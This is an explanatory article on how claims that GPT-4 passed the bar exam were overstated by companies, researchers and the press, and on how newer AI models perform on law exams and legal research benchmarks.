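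Some reports confused these senses. Sloan wrote for Reuters on 15 March 2023 that GPT-4's score was "enough to be admitted to practice law in most states", but no exam score is enough on its own. BestColleges' *OpenAI’s GPT-4 is Here. It’s Passing More Exams* (2023) went further and listed "becoming a licensed practitioner of law" among GPT-4's biggest accomplishments, although no state had licensed the model.

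### Who dropped the word "simulated"

OpenAI used the word "simulated" in its technical report and on its research page, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, left it out the same day. He said that GPT-4 could "pass a bar exam and score a 5 on several AP exams", according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman unveils the hotly anticipated GPT-4* (2023). The article mentions a "simulated" exam further down.

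Casetext, whose employees had helped to run the test, also left out that the exam was simulated. In a press release that Fisher Phillips (2023) linked to, it called GPT-4 the first large language model to pass the bar exam. Fisher Phillips is a law firm that had adopted Casetext's assistant, CoCounsel, two weeks earlier. In the heading of *Casetext’s CoCounsel is Powered by OpenAI’s GPT-4* (2023), the firm credits CoCounsel with passing the exam, although the team had tested GPT-4. The text below the heading correctly names GPT-4 and includes the words "a simulated version".

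On 15 March, the researchers posted their paper under the title *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported that day. Illinois Tech, where Katz teaches, announced in a press release that GPT-4 "has passed the Uniform Bar Exam". The release adds that this proved AI could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper* repeats that sentence almost word for word. On 19 April, Stanford Law School introduced an interview about the study by saying that Katz and colleagues had deployed GPT-4 to "take—and pass" the exam.

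Legal news sites mostly worked from these announcements and used the same wording. LawSites and Above the Law relied on Casetext's release, and neither used the qualifier. The ABA Journal quoted the researchers' own statement that GPT-4 "has indeed passed the bar". Courthouse News' *An AI bot has passed the bar exam. What happens next?* compared the failures of earlier models to a human candidate's unsuccessful attempts.

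Reporters who worked from OpenAI's own report usually included the word "simulated" somewhere. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, wrote in Fortune on 14 March about top-level scores on tests "including the bar exam", but called it a "simulated bar exam" several paragraphs later. The next day, also in Fortune, Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, used "simulated" from the start and mentioned that machine-learning experts already had doubts about the exam results. insideHPC's *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam* (2023) uses the word in the text but not in the headline.

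This small sample suggests that most of the change began with the sources. Casetext, the researchers and their universities all described the result as a plain pass, and all of them benefited from the attention. The press added headlines and a few errors of its own, such as the law licence. Alexander, writing for the New York State Bar Association in 2024, said OpenAI had announced that the chatbot finished the exam in six minutes, but that figure is not in OpenAI's technical report.

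Researchers still use such titles. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on past questions from 2024, worth 175 points with a pass mark of 93. Those points cover only the short-answer stage of the exam, and human candidates also have to write essays.

### How the press reported Martínez's paper

Martínez's paper came out in a journal at the end of March 2024. Some of the coverage suggested that GPT-4 had not passed the exam, but Martínez did not claim that.

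Fast Company Middle East asked in its headline whether GPT-4 had "really" passed. The article never answered the question, although it gave a score of 297 and pass marks no higher than 272. It also said that Martínez had reproduced the 297, but he reran only the multiple-choice section. Tech Brew wrongly called 297 the multiple-choice score, but it kept the word "simulated" and explained that the score was high enough to pass everywhere.

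Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* has a fair headline, and the article acknowledges that GPT-4's essays would have to be disastrous for it to fail. But it mistakenly puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of first-time test takers. Martínez estimated the 62nd percentile for that group and the 48th for those who passed, so the error makes an above-average result look below average. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the findings, a spokesperson pointed to a line in the technical report that says Casetext and Stanford CodeX ran the exam, which doesn't explain where the percentile came from.

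Boing Boing strayed furthest from the paper. It reported that attempts to replicate the claim had produced less impressive results, but Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score and lowered only the percentile. It also guessed that the exam had been in GPT-4's training data, which Martínez did not test.

### Whether a bar exam measures legal ability

Even if GPT-4 had passed an official sitting, that would not show that it could do a lawyer's job, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that it would show very little. Professional exams, and the bar exam especially, give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard format.

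They also argue that an exam score means something different for a model than for a person. A person who can answer bar questions has probably developed reasoning skills that are also useful at work, but a model was trained on so many similar questions that it may answer them with much shallower reasoning, even if it has never been trained on the exact ones on the test. It may then struggle with a new technology or a recent court decision that its training data barely covers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the linguist Emily Bender, who says that human tests lack "construct validity" for machines, meaning that they don't measure the ability they are supposed to.

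Martínez objected more specifically that the UBE tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers do not spend their time answering multiple-choice questions. Another objection was that human candidates sit the exam without notes, whereas GPT-4 has absorbed so much text that it is effectively taking an open-book exam. That objection matters more for comparing GPT-4's reasoning with a human's than for judging whether GPT-4 is useful, because lawyers can look things up at work too.

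Martínez considered the essays the part of the exam closest to legal practice, and they were GPT-4's weaker half. He told the New York State Bar Association course that GPT-4 had "particularly struggled on essay writing compared to practicing lawyers". But he had compared GPT-4's scores with an estimated distribution for candidates who had just passed. Nobody gave the essays to practising lawyers, and those who left law school decades ago might do badly on them.

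The people behind the test did not claim that GPT-4 could replace a lawyer. OpenAI described it as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" in the same sentence that announced its "human-level performance" on exams, and insideHPC quoted that sentence in full. A week before the launch, Katz said that AI would not replace lawyers and that there had to be a "human in the loop", according to Illinois Tech's *ChatGPT can almost pass bar exam, but AI won’t replace lawyers* (2023). Arredondo, Casetext's co-founder, told Stanford that GPT-4 alone was not good enough for lawyers to use professionally. He also said it was the first model "smart enough" to power professional products, one of which his company was selling. These cautions are hard to reconcile with Illinois Tech's statement that AI could now perform complex legal tasks at least as well as humans.

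Above the Law argued that the result discredited the exam instead, since states were licensing lawyers with a test that "a computer can now easily game". But a test can still be a good way to tell competent people from incompetent ones even if a machine can pass it by other means.

One good reply to the critics is that an exam can measure progress between models even if it measures little of legal practice. In tests by Katz's team, the published score rose from 213 for ChatGPT to 298 for GPT-4. Because both models had the same questions and graders, a lenient grader or an unrepresentative set of questions could not easily explain the 85-point gap. In its press release, Illinois Tech traced the multiple-choice score back further, from zero for GPT-2 to nearly 76% for GPT-4 in about four years. (Random guessing would get about 25%, so the zero presumably means that GPT-2 could not produce usable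 answers.) The comparison does not show which tasks a law firm could safely give to either model.

### What newer models have achieved on law exams

The faults in the claim about GPT-4 are not evidence about the models of late 2026. Researchers have tested much newer models on bar exams in several countries. The best ones now often reach the pass mark, though some of the same gaps between multiple-choice and written answers remain.

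In India, *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the highest-scoring human candidates. Gemini beat them on all four objective exams. Five graders also marked written answers by Gemini and a human on three exam papers. All five gave the human the higher total, by margins ranging from 9 to 50 points, though three preferred Gemini on the paper about advocacy and ethics.

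*TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, reached the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam. None reached the threshold for the exam for judges and prosecutors, which has the same questions but weights the subjects differently. Both results are incomplete because the researchers left out a Chinese essay that human candidates have to write. On Thai bar essays, the two best of eight models scored 20 out of 30 and the weakest scored 8, according to *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026). The conventional pass mark is 15, and 15 of the 42 students in the study reached it.

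Law-school exams give a more detailed picture. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, collected questions from 340 exams at the University of Zurich and have since added results for 2026 models. Three AI models mark each open answer against a professor's reference answer, and the lowest of the three marks counts. To check this method, three legal experts independently marked 50 answers. The AI mark was usually closer to the average of two experts' marks than the third expert's mark was.

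GPT-5 had the highest average on the open questions, 70 out of 100. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, averaged 57. University restrictions prevented Fan and colleagues from getting the students' marks, so we don't know how a 70 would rank among them.

Their multiple-choice experiment shows how much a score depends on the format. Each question has up to five statements, and each option labels a different combination of them true or false. Fan and colleagues gave the models the same questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69% with four options to 36% with 32. Five statements have 32 possible combinations, so a model has to judge all five correctly to choose the right option in the 32-option version. A model that judged each statement correctly 81% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 35% right (0.81⁵). The bar exam's four-option format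 is much easier. On a larger set of questions with 16 options, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got about 52%, while guessing would get 6%.

Progress has continued since then. *GPBam* (November 2026) tests 32 models on writing complete opinions in German public law, again with three AI judges. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67, and no other model scored above 44. The judges gave zero to a well-written expert answer to a different case, so sounding like a lawyer isn't enough to earn marks.

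### How newer models do on legal tasks

A comparison by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research services, supports the view that short questions are a poor guide to longer work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, tested the company's own model and its competitors on many benchmarks. These included LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks, and the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model works through the documents in a client's case.

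Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, scored 83% on LegalBench, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8's 82%. On the Harvey benchmark, Gemma scored 34% and Opus scored 87%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest LegalBench score of the ten large models, at 77%, but scored 83% on the Harvey tasks. Some of the difference may come from how well each model uses software tools rather than how well it understands law, but a lawyer who delegates a long task needs a model that can do both.

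The most demanding of these tests may be *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in October. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 research questions about American law, spending about four hours on each. They based the questions on new sets of facts so that a model could not simply reproduce a memorised answer. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions, and had up to three hours per question.

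For each question, the attorneys listed everything a correct answer had to contain, about nine items on average. An answer counts as fully correct only if it contains every item and its citations are correct. An AI judge marks the answers. In a test, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87% of items, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83%.

| Model | Fully correct | Partial credit | Fully correct without tools |
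|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

The first two columns differ so much because small error rates add up across items. A model that got each of nine items right 91% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a fully correct answer only 43% of the time. But the missing items were often important. On 29.5% of questions, averaged across the 13 models, the answer lacked at least one of the items the attorneys had weighted most heavily. On questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities, 20% of answers were fully correct, compared with 30% on the rest.

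The last column is relevant to the bar exam because GPT-4 took the exam without any tools. Claude Opus 4.8 gave four-fifths fewer fully correct answers when it had to work from memory. Most of its success at research therefore came from finding and reading the law, which the bar exam's multiple-choice and essay sections do not test.

These results do not show that the models are worse than lawyers, because Drozdov and colleagues did not report how often a human lawyer with the same tools and three hours would produce a fully correct answer. The models date from February to June 2026, so Claude Opus 5 is not among them. The questions all have objective answers, so they do not test negotiation, advising clients or deciding on a strategy.
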